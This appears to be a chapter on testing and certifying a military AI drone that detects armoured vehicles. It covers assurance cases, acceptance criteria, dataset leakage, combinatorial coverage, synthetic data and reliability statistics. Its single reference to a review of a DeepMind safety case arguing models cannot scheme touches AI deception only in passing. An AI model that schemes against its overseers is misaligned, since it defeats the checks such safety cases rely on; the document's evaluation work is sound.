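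The main case for the framework is that separate offices now review safety, cybersecurity, performance and ethics, and can miss a fault that involves more than one of these areas. Security testers may look for ordinary software flaws without trying pictures that an enemy has altered to fool the model. A safety board may approve a robot's mechanical parts without considering that such a picture could make it move dangerously. Both offices could then accept the robot without anyone examining the combination. If a single argument covered all four areas, the claim that the robot moves safely when an enemy interferes would have no supporting evidence, and a reviewer could see the gap. Kapusta and colleagues also expect faster fielding, because developers would no longer repeat tests and rewrite reports for each office.

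The framework sets no required level of performance or risk. Developers set the criteria that others use to express their confidence in the system, so a great deal depends on how willing those others are to object.

Critics doubt that the process encourages objections. People who set out to argue that a system is safe tend to look for supporting evidence and to read ambiguous results favourably, which is confirmation bias. Railway engineers have for many years used safety cases, which are assurance cases about safety. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, reported that researchers had found it extremely difficult, or even impossible, to produce a safety case free of this bias.

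Supporters accept that the danger is real. *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) argues that the best defence is vigorous and sceptical debate. Reviewers search for *defeaters*, which are reasons to doubt a claim, and the team making the claim has to answer each one. For example, a reviewer might object that every test flight took place between June and September although the envelope includes winter. The team could then fly again in January or narrow the envelope to exclude winter.

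They could also dismiss the objection, perhaps by arguing that bare trees make vehicles easier to see. *Defeater Cards* (2026) recommends recording the reasons for dismissing a defeater so that later reviewers can check them. Outsiders may also notice what the authors overlooked. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports that external reviewers found important gaps in a Google DeepMind safety case.

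As another safeguard, reviewers could put a number on their confidence in the case, but this is hard to do well. Suppose a case rests on ten claims, all of which must be true, and reviewers are 95 percent confident in each. If the claims are independent, confidence in the whole case is about 60 percent. If they are related, it could be anywhere from 50 to 95 percent, and reviewers seldom know how closely. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) found such estimates hard to produce, though trying to produce them could improve the case. *Defeater Cards* warns that people can manipulate confidence figures to create an illusion of rigour.

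*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) raises a more fundamental objection. It argues that the AI safety field has borrowed terms such as "safety case" from safety engineering to justify claims that nobody can verify, and that established engineering principles would rule out many AI systems for military use. Better debate about defeaters would not answer this objection if the evidence were missing.

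The replies to these critics make a case harder to fake, but they do not set a pass mark. A panel could still accept a drone that missed 8 percent of vehicles if it found the argument persuasive enough. An army can prevent this by fixing numerical limits before the test, using the case to connect the evidence, and ruling that no argument can excuse failure to meet a limit.

### A full set of criteria for the drone

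The drone's criteria can combine all five forms. Except for the 5 percent average, the figures below are illustrative, and a real army would derive them from its missions.

| Criterion | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Envelope | Farmland, villages and woodland edges in daylight, from 150 to 400 metres up, without snow or fog. Tanks, armoured carriers and self-propelled guns count, even under camouflage. Burnt-out hulls do not. |
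| Average misses | At most 5 percent of vehicles, with half of them on farmland, 30 percent in villages and 20 percent at woodland edges |
| Misses in each condition | At most 10 percent for each terrain, vehicle type, kind of camouflage and band of height, and at most 15 percent at woodland edges in low sun |
| False alarms | At most two per flight hour over ground without vehicles, and at most four over any one terrain |
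| Warning time | Within 10 seconds of the vehicle coming into view, for 95 percent of the vehicles found |
| Prohibition | The drone never leaves its assigned area. Conventional software enforces this, and lands the drone if it cannot establish its position to within 50 metres. |
| Comparison | Crews with the model miss fewer vehicles than equally trained crews who search the same video without it |
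| Edge of the envelope | A warning within 30 seconds in at least 95 percent of flights into snow, fog or darkness, and withdrawal for at most 2 percent of flying time inside the envelope |
| Assurance case | Accepted by an assessor outside the programme, with a recorded answer to every defeater |

All the limits apply to the compressed model on the aircraft, at a single cut-off. A vehicle counts as found if the model reports it at least once while it is in view.

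The army fixes the mix of terrain so that nobody can improve the average by adding easy farmland. A model that missed 2 percent on farmland, 5 percent in villages and 10 percent at woodland edges would average 4.5 percent and pass. One that missed 1, 3 and 16 percent would have nearly the same average, 4.6 percent, but would fail because its miss rate at woodland edges is too high. Model A, with about 140 false alarms an hour, would have about 70 times the number the false-alarm limit allows.

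For each added limit, testers need enough vehicles in that condition to judge it separately, and a good model has another chance to fail through bad luck. Separate limits therefore make sense only for conditions that an enemy could exploit or that crews will often meet.

The army also needs to decide in advance what to do if the drone meets every limit but one. The Defense Department's autonomy guidebook describes *task-based certification*, in which a system qualifies for some tasks first and for others later, much as a trainee does. If the drone failed only at woodland edges, the army could accept it for farmland and villages. Crews would then need another way to search the trees, because an enemy who learned of the restriction would hide vehicles there.

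## Test data and the question of coverage

The meaning of the army's criteria depends largely on the test pictures. For example, the meaning of a limit on misses at woodland edges depends on which woods the testers photographed, in which months, and whether the annotators labelled a tank with only its barrel showing. Conventional software has written requirements, but Lanus and Freeman (2025) explain in *Combinatorial Testing Applications for Artificial Intelligence Metacognition* that developers of learned systems often derive the requirements implicitly from the training data and may not know in advance which conditions affect the result.

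When a system's behaviour cannot be fully specified, labelled test data partly replaces the specification. Each label fixes the right answer for one picture, and the choice of pictures determines which situations are tested. If every tank in the set faces the camera, a drone can pass without anyone having checked whether it recognises a tank from behind.

### Four datasets

The Defense Department's manual divides a programme's data into four sets.

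| Dataset | Who holds it | What they may use it for |
|---|---|---|
| Training | The developer, with access for testers | Setting the model's adjustable numbers, but never evaluating operational performance |
| Validation | The developer, with access for testers | Checking how well the model is learning and choosing settings, such as how long to train |
| Test | The developer and the testers | Measuring the capabilities and limits of the finished model |
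| Independent test | The testers only | Evaluating operational performance on pictures new to the developer |

Both sides hold the third set, so they can confirm that they get the same result from the same model. But the pictures in the set may come from the same population as the training data, such as one summer's flights over one training ground. A good score is then weak evidence of how the model will perform in other places.

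That evidence has to come from the independent set, which must not share any items with the other three sets. It must represent real operations, using existing scenarios such as those for defence planning. It combines familiar and new kinds of picture and allows for faulty inputs, such as frames from a mud-splashed lens. The programme manager and the test organisations appoint a trusted agent to help build and maintain the test data, and the operational test agency withholds the reserved pictures.

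### Leakage and reuse

Banning items that appear in both the training and test sets does not exclude near copies, such as neighbouring frames from one video. If half the test vehicles have near copies in the training set, and the model misses 1 percent of those and 8 percent of the rest, its measured miss rate is 4.5 percent. The model would meet a 5 percent limit even though it misses 8 percent of the vehicles it has not seen before.

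Engineers can prevent this by assigning whole flights to one set or the other before they extract any frames. A stricter rule would also separate individual vehicles and places. Such rules have a drawback. According to *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (Lanus, Lee and Freeman, 2024), keeping each flight's frames together is one of the ways a split can harm the resulting model. If only one flight took place in rain, for instance, either the training set or the test set will contain no rain.

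A withheld set also loses value each time the developer learns a score from it. Suppose a model's true miss rate is 6 percent, the set contains 400 vehicles, and a model passes if it misses 20 or fewer. The model has about a 23 percent chance of passing by luck. If the developer submits ten slightly different versions that are no better, and their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is about 93 percent. Versions of one model tend to make the same mistakes, which lowers that figure. The developer can raise it again by keeping whichever changes improved the last score.

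The manual does not limit the number of attempts, but it does provide for the independent set to grow. Testers could save the new pictures for the deciding test, tell the developer only whether a version passed, record every attempt, and move used pictures into the shared set.

### Measuring similarity

The manual's first example of a measure of test adequacy is how similar the test data is to the training data. In *Artificial Intelligence Certification in Operational Environments*, Cody, Adams and colleagues (2020) used an existing neural network to reduce each picture to a short list of numbers, then measured how far new pictures lay from the training pictures on those numbers. Comparing pictures pixel by pixel would be a poor measure of similarity, because moving the camera slightly changes most of the pixels but not the scene. To decide what counted as far, they split the training set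 into parts and measured the distances between the parts.

Their reason for measuring distance comes from a theoretical limit on a model's error in a new place:

error in the new place ≤ error in the old place + distance between the two + a constant

A short distance helps limit how badly the model can perform, but the model may still perform well when the distance is long. The constant depends partly on the model's complexity, so the limit may be too loose to be useful for a large image model. The team used the formula as a guide to what to measure and tested the idea by experiment.

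Researchers trained a model to recognise aircraft on about 22,000 overhead images of Southern California, then tested it on about 10,000 from Northern California. By a measure of distance between images, the Northern aircraft the model missed were further from the Southern images than those it found. Among images with no aircraft, the distance was nearly the same whether the model was right or wrong. In this case, distance gave some warning of missed aircraft but almost none of false alarms.

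*Coverage*, from the documentation for DataEval, a software tool for checking datasets, describes a simpler measure, in which a picture is uncovered if the dataset has too few others like it. The tool can find gaps that nobody thought to list. For example, a collection might contain many pictures of cows and many of beaches, but only one or two of a cow on a beach.

Testers need to compare the test pictures with both the training pictures and the place where the army will fight. High similarity to the training pictures is a bad sign, because the developer may have leaked one set into the other. But the test pictures should resemble the place where the army will fight, since the score may otherwise be irrelevant there.

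### Covering every pair of conditions

The manual's second example compares combinations of conditions in the data with those in the operating environment. Testers of conventional software often check that their tests have run every part of the code. This check reveals little about a neural network, which runs much the same code whatever the input. In *Measurements to Improve AI/ML Training Data Sets*, Kuhn, Raunak and colleagues (2024) argue for measuring the inputs instead, because accidents often involve several conditions at once. One of their examples is a camera that failed to recognise a white truck against a bright sky. White trucks and bright skies are both common, so a dataset could contain many of each without any image that shows them together.

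*Combinatorial coverage* measures how many such combinations a dataset contains. Testers list the factors that might matter, divide each into a few settings, and count:

coverage = combinations present in the data / combinations possible

Ten factors with three settings each have 3¹⁰ = 59,049 complete combinations. They have only 405 pairs of settings, nine for each of the 45 pairs of factors. Each run covers 45 pairs of settings, so a few well-chosen runs can cover them all. The table below covers every pair of settings for four factors of the drone's test in nine flights, although there are 81 complete combinations.

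| Flight | Terrain | Light | Height | Camouflage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Farmland | High sun | 150 m | None |
| 2 | Farmland | Low sun | 275 m | Net |
| 3 | Farmland | Overcast | 400 m | Paint |
| 4 | Village | High sun | 275 m | Paint |
| 5 | Village | Low sun | 400 m | None |
| 6 | Village | Overcast | 150 m | Net |
| 7 | Woodland edge | High sun | 400 m | Net |
| 8 | Woodland edge | Low sun | 150 m | Paint |
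| 9 | Woodland edge | Overcast | 275 m | None |

Using the same table twice covers ten factors in 18 runs. Each factor takes its own square in a four-by-four grid. In the first nine runs, factors in the grid's top row follow the pattern of the terrain column above, those in the second row follow the light column, and so on. In the next nine, a factor's column in the grid determines its pattern instead. Any two factors are in different rows or different columns, so all nine pairs of their settings occur in at least one half of the runs.

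### What pairwise coverage leaves out

Pairwise testing relies on the observation that most software failures come from interactions between a few parameters, as *Active Learning with Combinatorial Coverage* (2023) explains. It can therefore miss a failure that needs three conditions at once. The nine flights include every pair of low sun, a woodland edge and a net, but never all three together. With ten factors there are 3,240 combinations of three settings, and 18 runs can include at most 2,160 of them, so at least a third go untested.

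One run per pair of settings is much weaker evidence for a learned system than for conventional software, which normally gives the same answer under the same listed settings. The drone may find one tank under a net and miss the next because of a difference nobody listed. Eighteen runs can show where the model has been tried, but they are far too few to establish a miss rate. If the model fails on flight 8, the testers cannot tell which of the six pairs in that flight was responsible.

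The result depends heavily on the list of factors and on how testers divide them. If they treat all heights from 150 to 400 metres as one setting, a dataset with pictures from only one height in that range has full coverage of that factor. If they leave out the direction the tank faces, no coverage figure will show that every tank faces the camera. The Acquisition Innovation Research Center's *Digital Transformation in Test and Evaluation for AI/ML, Autonomous, and Evolving Systems* (2024), a report by a group of universities for the test director, says that it is not always clear how to divide a factor. It also notes that testers with a store of pictures have to choose among those that exist, whereas programmers testing software can write any test case they need.

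### Whether coverage predicts performance

Virginia Tech led the research for the test director. Its staff had earlier taken part in the California experiment, where the team described each picture by 12 measures of colour and brightness, divided each measure into three ranges, and paired each range with the label "plane" or "no plane". Of the 72 possible combinations, the Southern pictures contained 60 and the Northern pictures 67.

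The researchers then counted the combinations in each region that were missing from the other. Critics had objected to earlier coverage measures because most possible combinations never occur naturally, and comparing two real datasets avoids that problem. Eight of the 67 Northern combinations were missing from the South, but only one of the 60 Southern combinations was missing from the North. All eight involved pictures of planes, including dark ones.

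Cody and colleagues wanted 98 percent accuracy in Northern California, but the model trained in Southern California achieved 93 percent. According to Lanus and Freeman, a model trained in the North lost no accuracy when used in the South. Coverage therefore correctly indicated that moving a model from south to north was harder. But this is a single comparison between two regions, and a random guess would have had a 50 percent chance of being right.

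The team also tried to repair the Southern model. They found 157 Northern pictures with combinations of five settings that were missing from the South, added them to the training data, and reached 97 percent on the remaining Northern pictures. Adding the same number at random gave 95 percent. This difference may overstate the benefit of choosing pictures by coverage, because the two models were tested on different pictures. The first model's test left out the 157 unfamiliar pictures, which made up about 1.6 percent of the Northern set. If they were all hard to classify, leaving them out could explain most of the two-point difference.

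A later experiment examined cause and effect more carefully to find out which factors belong on the list. According to the Acquisition Innovation Research Center, the researchers trained 31 small object-detection models on real satellite pictures of aircraft, leaving one setting of one factor out of each model's training data. For example, one model might see no pictures from one type of landscape. All the training sets were the same size. The team then compared each model's results on pictures with and without the missing setting, and included a randomly generated factor as a control.

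Leaving out a type of landscape, an hour of the day or a level of image resolution affected both precision and recall. Season affected only recall, and the satellite's viewing angle and the random factor had no significant effect. The evidence is strongest for landscape and hour, for which Lanus, Lee and Freeman report p-values below 0.003 on every measure. Differences that large would be very unlikely if those factors had no effect. The effect of season on recall, with a p-value of 0.038, could easily be luck, because testing five factors that have no effect gives about a 23 percent chance that at least one p-value will fall below the usual limit of 0.05.

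The number of models this method requires grows quickly. With ten factors of three settings each, leaving out every setting in turn would take 30 models, and leaving out every pair of settings would take 405.

Other results broadly agree with those of the California experiment. Lanus and Freeman report that, on a modified set of handwritten digits, a model did better on test images whose combinations had all appeared in training. The Acquisition Innovation Research Center found that performance varied more on combinations missing from the training data. Performance is therefore hard to predict where coverage has gaps, though the model may still do well there.

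The measure's usefulness depends heavily on the dataset. *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics to Anticipate Classification Error* (2023) addressed this by using a program to learn the factors from the data. On six public datasets, the learned factors separated correctly classified items from wrongly classified ones more clearly. But they have no plain names, so a tester could not turn one into an instruction such as "fly again in low sun".

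The people who developed these measures also ran most of the experiments, and no experiment establishes a level of coverage at which a model is safe to accept. The evidence justifies using a list of missing combinations to choose the next flights, but not passing a drone because its test data covers 90 percent of all pairs.

### The Air Force's missile detector

An Air Force test from 2021 shows how a condition the data did not cover can affect a system's performance. That December, Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior Air Force intelligence officer, described an experimental target-recognition program that had performed well in ideal conditions, according to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. Engineers first tried the program on a sensor with a slanting view of one surface-to-surface missile, then switched to a sensor used to look for several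 missiles from almost directly above.

Accuracy fell to about 25 percent, while the program's stated confidence remained at 90 percent. Simpson blamed the training data, not the algorithm. Crews who relied on the stated confidence would have had no warning that anything was wrong.

The viewing angle, the sensor and the number of missiles all changed, and Simpson did not separate their effects, though people often retell the case as a failure caused by the viewing angle. He also did not say how many pictures the test used. The satellite experiment found no effect from viewing angle, but satellites take images from above, so it is weak evidence about a change from an oblique view to a vertical one.

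A test set drawn from the first sensor would not have revealed the weakness, however many pictures it contained, but a coverage check would have caught it before the test if someone had listed the sensor or the angle as a factor.

Filling such gaps is harder for armed forces than for car makers. As Defense One pointed out, a company can photograph pedestrians from any angle, but few people can do the same with Chinese or Russian missiles. Armed forces may have many overhead images but very little else.

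### Synthetic data

Developers can fill some gaps with synthetic pictures, made by altering real ones or by drawing scenes with a computer. The Defense Department's manual allows even the independent test set to be entirely synthetic. For the drone, synthetic pictures could show a rare enemy vehicle from every height and in every kind of light.

Altering existing pictures can reproduce only some conditions. Seif, Sonanis and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems*, blurred drone video to imitate poorer cameras. Blurring a side view of a tank can imitate a dirty lens, but it can't show the tank from above. To produce that view, somebody has to build a computer model of the tank, and the resulting picture will contain only the details that person knew about and included.

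The same paper describes using video-game scenes alongside real combat footage so that engineers can compare a model's performance on both. It concludes that testers still need ways to measure how much simulated and real data differ, and how much the difference affects the results. Testers could check this directly by photographing 200 real scenes, reproducing them on a computer, and running the model on both sets. If the model missed 8 percent of the vehicles in the real scenes but only 2 percent in the simulated ones, the simulated scenes would be too easy. However, this check requires real pictures, so testers can't use it where they have none, which is where they most need simulated scenes.

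Synthetic data can also reintroduce leakage. If the developer and the testers use the same graphics software, their pictures may share textures, shadows and vehicle outlines even though no picture appears in both sets. A model could learn to recognise the software's version of a tank and score well on the independent set, then fail on real tanks. The testers can reduce this risk by using different software and 3D vehicle models from the developer's.

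In a trial by the Acquisition Innovation Research Center, a mixture of simple and detailed driving simulations reduced uncertainty about a vision system to a set level at 63 percent less cost than the most detailed simulations alone. All the scenes were simulated, so the trial did not show that the simple ones predict performance on a real road.

The army should also score real and synthetic pictures separately. Suppose a test includes 400 real vehicles, of which the drone misses 40, and 600 synthetic ones, of which it misses 6. Its combined miss rate is 4.6 percent, which meets the requirement, but it misses 10 percent of the real vehicles.

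## What a passed test proves about rare failures

Testers can use only a limited number of pictures and flights, however well they choose them. A few dozen vehicles are enough to expose a drone that misses one in five, but not to show much about a *rare failure*, which happens so seldom, or under such unusual conditions, that testers cannot expect to see it in any test they can afford. A short formula gives the failure rate that a passed test rules out, but its assumptions are often false for learned systems.

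### Counting trials without a failure

Suppose the drone misses a share *p* of the armoured vehicles in view. It finds any one vehicle with probability 1 − *p*, so if the results are independent it finds *n* in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Testers who want confidence *C* that the true miss rate is lower than *p* choose *n* so that a drone with that miss rate would have only a 1 − *C* chance of a perfect score:

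(1 − p)ⁿ = 1 − C

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p)

At 95 percent confidence, a test needs 59 vehicles without a miss to rule out a miss rate of 5 percent or higher, 299 to rule out 1 percent and 2,995 to rule out 0.1 percent. At ten vehicles a day, the first test would last six days and the third about ten months.

The *rule of three* gives nearly the same answers without logarithms. After *n* trials without a failure, testers can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. The rule works because ln(0.05) is close to −3 and, for small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*.

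Confidence of 95 percent means that a drone exactly at the limit would pass only about one such test in 20. The chance that a drone that passed is better than the limit may not be 95 percent, because it also depends on how likely that was before the test.

A drone with a measured miss rate of 5 percent may have a higher true rate. If it misses 1 of 20 vehicles in a test, the true rate could be as high as 22 percent at the same level of confidence. If it misses 100 of 2,000, the upper limit is 5.9 percent. To keep the upper limit to 5 percent, it could miss no more than 83 of the 2,000. The army therefore has to state whether its criterion applies to the measured rate or to the upper limit.

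### The buyer's risk and the developer's risk

A rule that allows no misses protects the buyer from a bad drone but often rejects a good one. Statisticians call the chance of accepting a bad system the *consumer's risk* and the chance of rejecting a good one the *producer's risk*. Testers can reduce the producer's risk by allowing a few misses, but they then need more vehicles to keep the consumer's risk at 5 percent.

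| Misses allowed | Vehicles needed | Chance of passing with a true miss rate of 5% | 2% | 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 5% | 30% | 55% |
| 1 | 93 | 5% | 44% | 76% |
| 3 | 153 | 5% | 63% | 93% |

Under the strictest rule, a drone five times better than required would fail the test almost half the time. This would also hurt the army, which might send the developer to fix a fault that did not exist.

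*Assurance for sample size determination in reliability demonstration testing* (2019) recommends choosing the size of a test by the probability that the system will pass. Planners calculate this probability from their beliefs about how reliable the system is, but judge the results using a separate and possibly more sceptical set of beliefs. If they thought the drone's miss rate was equally likely to be 1 or 2 percent, it would have a 43 percent chance of passing the 59-vehicle test and a 78 percent chance of passing the 153-vehicle test.

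Setting a separate limit for each condition requires more test vehicles and makes the test harder to pass. To support a 10 percent limit on the miss rate for one terrain, the model must detect 29 vehicles without a miss. A model that misses 3 percent of vehicles on every terrain would pass on any one terrain 41 percent of the time, but on all three of the drone's terrains only 7 percent of the time.

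### How staged tests break the assumptions

The formula requires independent trials, an unchanged system, and conditions that appear in the test as often as they do in use.

Trials are rarely independent on a test range. Suppose testers park 60 vehicles in six groups of ten and the drone finds them all. The vehicles in a group share the same trees, light and background, so whatever makes one easy to find may make all ten easy. In the extreme case, the test amounts to only six trials and rules out only miss rates above 39 percent. Salako and Zhao (2022) explain in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* that failures can cluster too, because a system's surroundings can lead it into a set of inputs that cause failures and keep it there for a while.

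Developers also change learned systems during testing. If the developer retrains the model after 30 vehicles, and the new version finds the next 30, the army has two short tests of two models. Each test rules out only miss rates above 9.5 percent, and the same problem arises with every later update.

The mix of conditions in a staged test differs from the mix in use, because testers avoid dangerous weather and test more in conditions that worry them. Suppose they fly 40 ordinary missions with no failures and 20 missions in a difficult condition with eight failures. The raw failure rate is 13 percent. If only 5 percent of real missions meet that condition, the weighted estimate is 0.95 × 0 + 0.05 × 40 percent, or 2 percent. Testers can correct for a known difference this way, but they cannot correct for conditions they left out.

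### Hidden conditions and misleading averages

Even a perfectly representative test can miss an unusual condition. If the drone meets such a condition in 1 mission in 200, the chance that it never appears in 60 missions is 0.995⁶⁰, or 74 percent. The army would have to fly 598 missions for a 95 percent chance of meeting it at least once.

Meeting the condition once may not reveal the defect. If the drone fails in that condition half the time, testers need 1,197 missions for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one failure. An army flying 40 missions a day would meet the condition about every five days, so a defect that the test would probably miss could appear in the first week or two of a war.

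A defect can also be common enough for testers to see, yet disappear into the average. Suppose the drone fails in 0.5 percent of ordinary missions and in 40 percent of missions flown in one condition, such as low sun, which accounts for 5 percent of the total:

0.95 × 0.5% + 0.05 × 40% = 2.475%

The overall failure rate of about 2.5 percent meets a 5 percent limit, even though four-fifths of the failures come from one-twentieth of the missions. An enemy who learned of the defect could exploit it by moving only when the sun is low.

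A longer representative test would estimate the 2.5 percent more precisely but would not make the drone acceptable. The remedy is to set a separate limit for low sun and fly enough missions in that condition to judge whether the drone meets it. Testers who waited for 29 low-sun missions to arise naturally would have to fly about 580 missions, so scheduling them or deliberately searching for failures takes far fewer flights.

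### The impossibility argument

Two papers from 1993 argued that testing cannot demonstrate the reliability that some software needs. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* considered a system that is allowed a one-in-a-billion probability of failure during a ten-hour mission. A system at that limit fails on average once in 10 billion hours, so testers running one copy would wait an average of more than a million years for the first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the average wait would still be 114 years.

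Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, also examined two shortcuts. One is to repair each fault as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. In one experiment, a program failed on 98 percent of inputs after the first repair and on 0.08 percent after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would need 23 repairs to become reliable enough, and finding the twenty-third fault would take about 340,000 years of testing.

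The other shortcut is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the majority output. If each version fails once in a million runs, independently of the others, two or more fail together only about three times in a trillion. But testers could confirm that independence only through an impossibly long search for joint failures. When the researchers Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, they found far more joint failures than independence would predict. Two image models trained on the same pictures may also fail together more often than independence would predict.

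Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion with a different argument. If an observer starts with no opinion about a program's reliability and sees it run for a time *t*₀ without failing, the probability that it will run for a further time *t* without failing is *t*₀ / (*t* + *t*₀). After 1,000 hours without a failure, the program therefore has only an even chance of running for another 1,000 without one.

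They also showed that repairs bring diminishing returns. In tests of a command and control system, the total running time rose almost twelvefold between the 40th and 130th failures, from 6,380 units to 74,364, but the estimated mean time to the next failure rose less than fourfold, from 289 units to 1,054.

A developer's good record adds less assurance than it seems to. An observer with no prior opinion who has seen a method succeed in all of *n* projects should put the chance of success in the next at (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2), which is 86 percent after five projects.

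The argument concerns extreme requirements, and the drone's 5 percent limit is far less strict. The argument matters more for an armed drone. To show with 95 percent confidence that the drone attacks the wrong target no more than once per 100,000 flight hours, the army needs about 300,000 flight hours without such an attack. A hundred drones flying eight hours a day would take just over a year to complete those hours, and the developer could not change the model during that time.

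In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini denied that they had ever set a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show. Fast computers had since made very long simulated tests feasible, but doubts then shifted to whether the simulation and the method of judging each answer could be trusted. Their 1993 paper suggested designing the surrounding system so that no software needs extreme reliability, much as the drone's boundary monitor reduces how reliable the image model needs to be.

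Car makers also want shorter tests. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) reviews ways to reduce field testing of driver assistance and automated driving, and finds none that could fully replace it. Each of the main methods reduces the number of trials by making additional assumptions.

### Starting from prior knowledge

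Bayesian statistics combines test results with a *prior*, a statement of how likely each failure rate was before the test. Suppose half the drones that developers submit miss 1 percent of vehicles and half miss 5 percent. A drone that finds all 59 vehicles in a test then has a 92 percent chance of being one that misses 1 percent. If only one submitted drone in ten misses 1 percent and the rest miss 5 percent, the same result gives a 56 percent chance.

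The prior can come from earlier tests, simulation or expert opinion, which is useful because, as *Bayesian Statistics* (2024) points out, many modern systems do not fail at all during testing. The difficulty is deciding how much the earlier evidence should count. Suppose the drone found all 100 vehicles in developmental testing, and the army wants a 95 percent probability that its miss rate is at most 5 percent. If all miss rates were equally likely before any testing, the weight given to the earlier result determines the size of the operational test:

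| Weight of each developmental result | Operational vehicles needed without a miss |
|---|---|
| None | 58 |
| One-tenth | 48 |
| One-half | 8 |
| Full | 0 |

If prior information is given full weight, the drone passes before any soldier has used it. DOT&E's *Bayesian Methods*, guidance from the test director's office, rules out priors so strong that testers can learn virtually nothing from operational data. It also requires the master plan to state how the analysis will use prior information. The army would have to justify a weight of one-half for the drone before anyone saw the operational results.

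### Assuming the worst

*Conservative Bayesian inference* asks an assessor for only a few beliefs instead of a complete prior. The method considers every prior consistent with those beliefs and uses the one least favourable to the system. Suppose the assessor has confidence *θ* that the failure rate is no higher than an engineering goal *ε*, and the army requires a rate of at most *b*. After *n* trials without a failure, the lowest confidence the assessor can justify is:

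θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − b)ⁿ]

If the goal is a miss rate of 1 percent and the limit is 5 percent, an assessor who starts 90 percent confident that the system meets the goal needs 19 vehicles without a miss to become 95 percent confident that it is within the limit. One who starts 75 percent confident needs 45, and one who starts 50 percent confident needs 72. The method doesn't require anyone to invent a full prior, but someone still has to justify the starting confidence.

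Salako and Zhao extended the method to assessors who doubt that trials are independent, and found that a long perfect run can eventually lower confidence. Suppose the assessor starts 75 percent confident that the drone meets the goal and allows a 5 percent chance that results tend to repeat. In the worst case, confidence in the drone peaks at 88 percent after about 55 vehicles, then falls to 68 percent after 200 and 44 percent after 300.

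A drone with a 1 percent miss rate would probably miss at least one vehicle in a test of 300. A perfect score may therefore mean that the test was too easy or that nobody noticed the misses. A few isolated failures can support more confidence than none, though each additional failure requires much more testing.

Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, studied a safety monitor whose log might or might not distinguish false alarms from misses. In one of their cases, the vaguer log led to the more optimistic conclusion. An assessor who knows only that a failure occurred can regain confidence through further successes, but one who knows that it was a false alarm may never regain it, because a good monitor might have produced almost no false alarms. Justifying a minimum rate for each kind of error separately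 allows the better-informed assessor to regain confidence too, so the drone's testers should record misses and false alarms separately and collect evidence on both.

Salako and Muhammad also describe a proposal by Bishop and colleagues to link conservative estimates to staged deployment. An army might field ten drones first and add more as their record justified it. This would limit the harm while evidence is scarce, but the first users would bear a risk that the test had not ruled out.

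### Stopping a test early

Testers often look at results as they arrive, and an ordinary significance test does not account for this. *Bayes with No Shame* (2026) ran 10,000 simulations of a fair coin and tested each for bias after 10, 20, 50, 100 and 200 tosses. Each check had a nominal error rate of 5 percent, but in 16.5 percent of the simulations at least one check wrongly found bias. A drone programme that stopped testing at the first favourable result would increase the buyer's risk in the same way.

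In a *sequential test*, testers can check the results repeatedly as they come in, because the rule for stopping accounts for those checks. For the drone, they can track the probability of the results so far if it misses 1 percent of vehicles, divided by their probability if it misses 5 percent. Each vehicle found multiplies this ratio by 0.99/0.95, or about 1.04, and each miss divides it by five. The army accepts the drone if the ratio reaches 20 and rejects it if the ratio falls to one-twentieth. A drone that misses 5 percent of vehicles has at most a 1 in 20 chance of being accepted, however often testers check.

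With no misses, the drone passes after 73 vehicles, compared with 59 in the fixed test. With one miss, it passes after 113. In return, the army can reject a very bad drone quickly, for example after two misses among the first seven vehicles. A drone with a true miss rate of 2 percent could keep the test going for several hundred vehicles, so planners also need to set a maximum length.

Holmes and Walker (2026), in *Predicting fixed-sample test decisions enables anytime-valid inference*, show how to convert any test with a fixed sample size into one that testers may stop at any time. At each step, their procedure estimates the probability that the full test would reject the hypothesis. Ferry, Crookston and Ahmed (2024), in *Adaptive Test & Evaluation via Bayesian Decision Theory*, apply a related idea to defence testing, updating what testers know about a system as results arrive.

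Sequential tests still need representative trials, and their order now matters too. If the schedule puts farmland in the first week and woodland edges in the second, the drone could pass before it has been tested at a woodland edge. Testers can prevent this by randomising the order or requiring a minimum number of vehicles in each condition.

### Pooling results from earlier tests

The Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E) wants to use data from a system's whole life, including contractor tests and early field use. In its annual report, the office argues that live testing across all combat scenarios is not feasible and supports combining data from several independent tests.

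Analysts have combined test data on the Stryker, a family of Army armoured vehicles. Dickinson, Freeman and colleagues used statistical models to do this in *Statistical Methods for Combining Information* because a single test can seldom verify a demanding reliability requirement. *Improving Reliability Estimates* justifies pooling data from different variants on the grounds that they share a chassis. In a *hierarchical model*, each variant has its own failure rate, but the model treats the rates as related, so the estimate for a variant with few test miles also uses data from the others.

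Krometis, Provost and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparison of Bayesian Methods for Integrated Test and Evaluation*, compared several ways of combining the Stryker's developmental and operational data. They found the approach promising but stressed that defensible results depend on careful, justifiable assumptions.

Those assumptions are harder to justify for an image model than for a chassis. Suppose the drone misses 2 of 200 vehicles in developmental tests and 3 of 20 in operational ones. The pooled result, 5 misses in 220, would demonstrate a miss rate below 5 percent at 95 percent confidence. But the drone missed 15 percent of the vehicles in the operational test. If its true miss rate were 1 percent, as in the developmental tests, it would miss 3 or more of 20 only about once in a thousand such tests. The two sets of results probably describe different conditions or different versions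 of the model, so testers should find out why they differ before combining them.

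## Looking for failures deliberately

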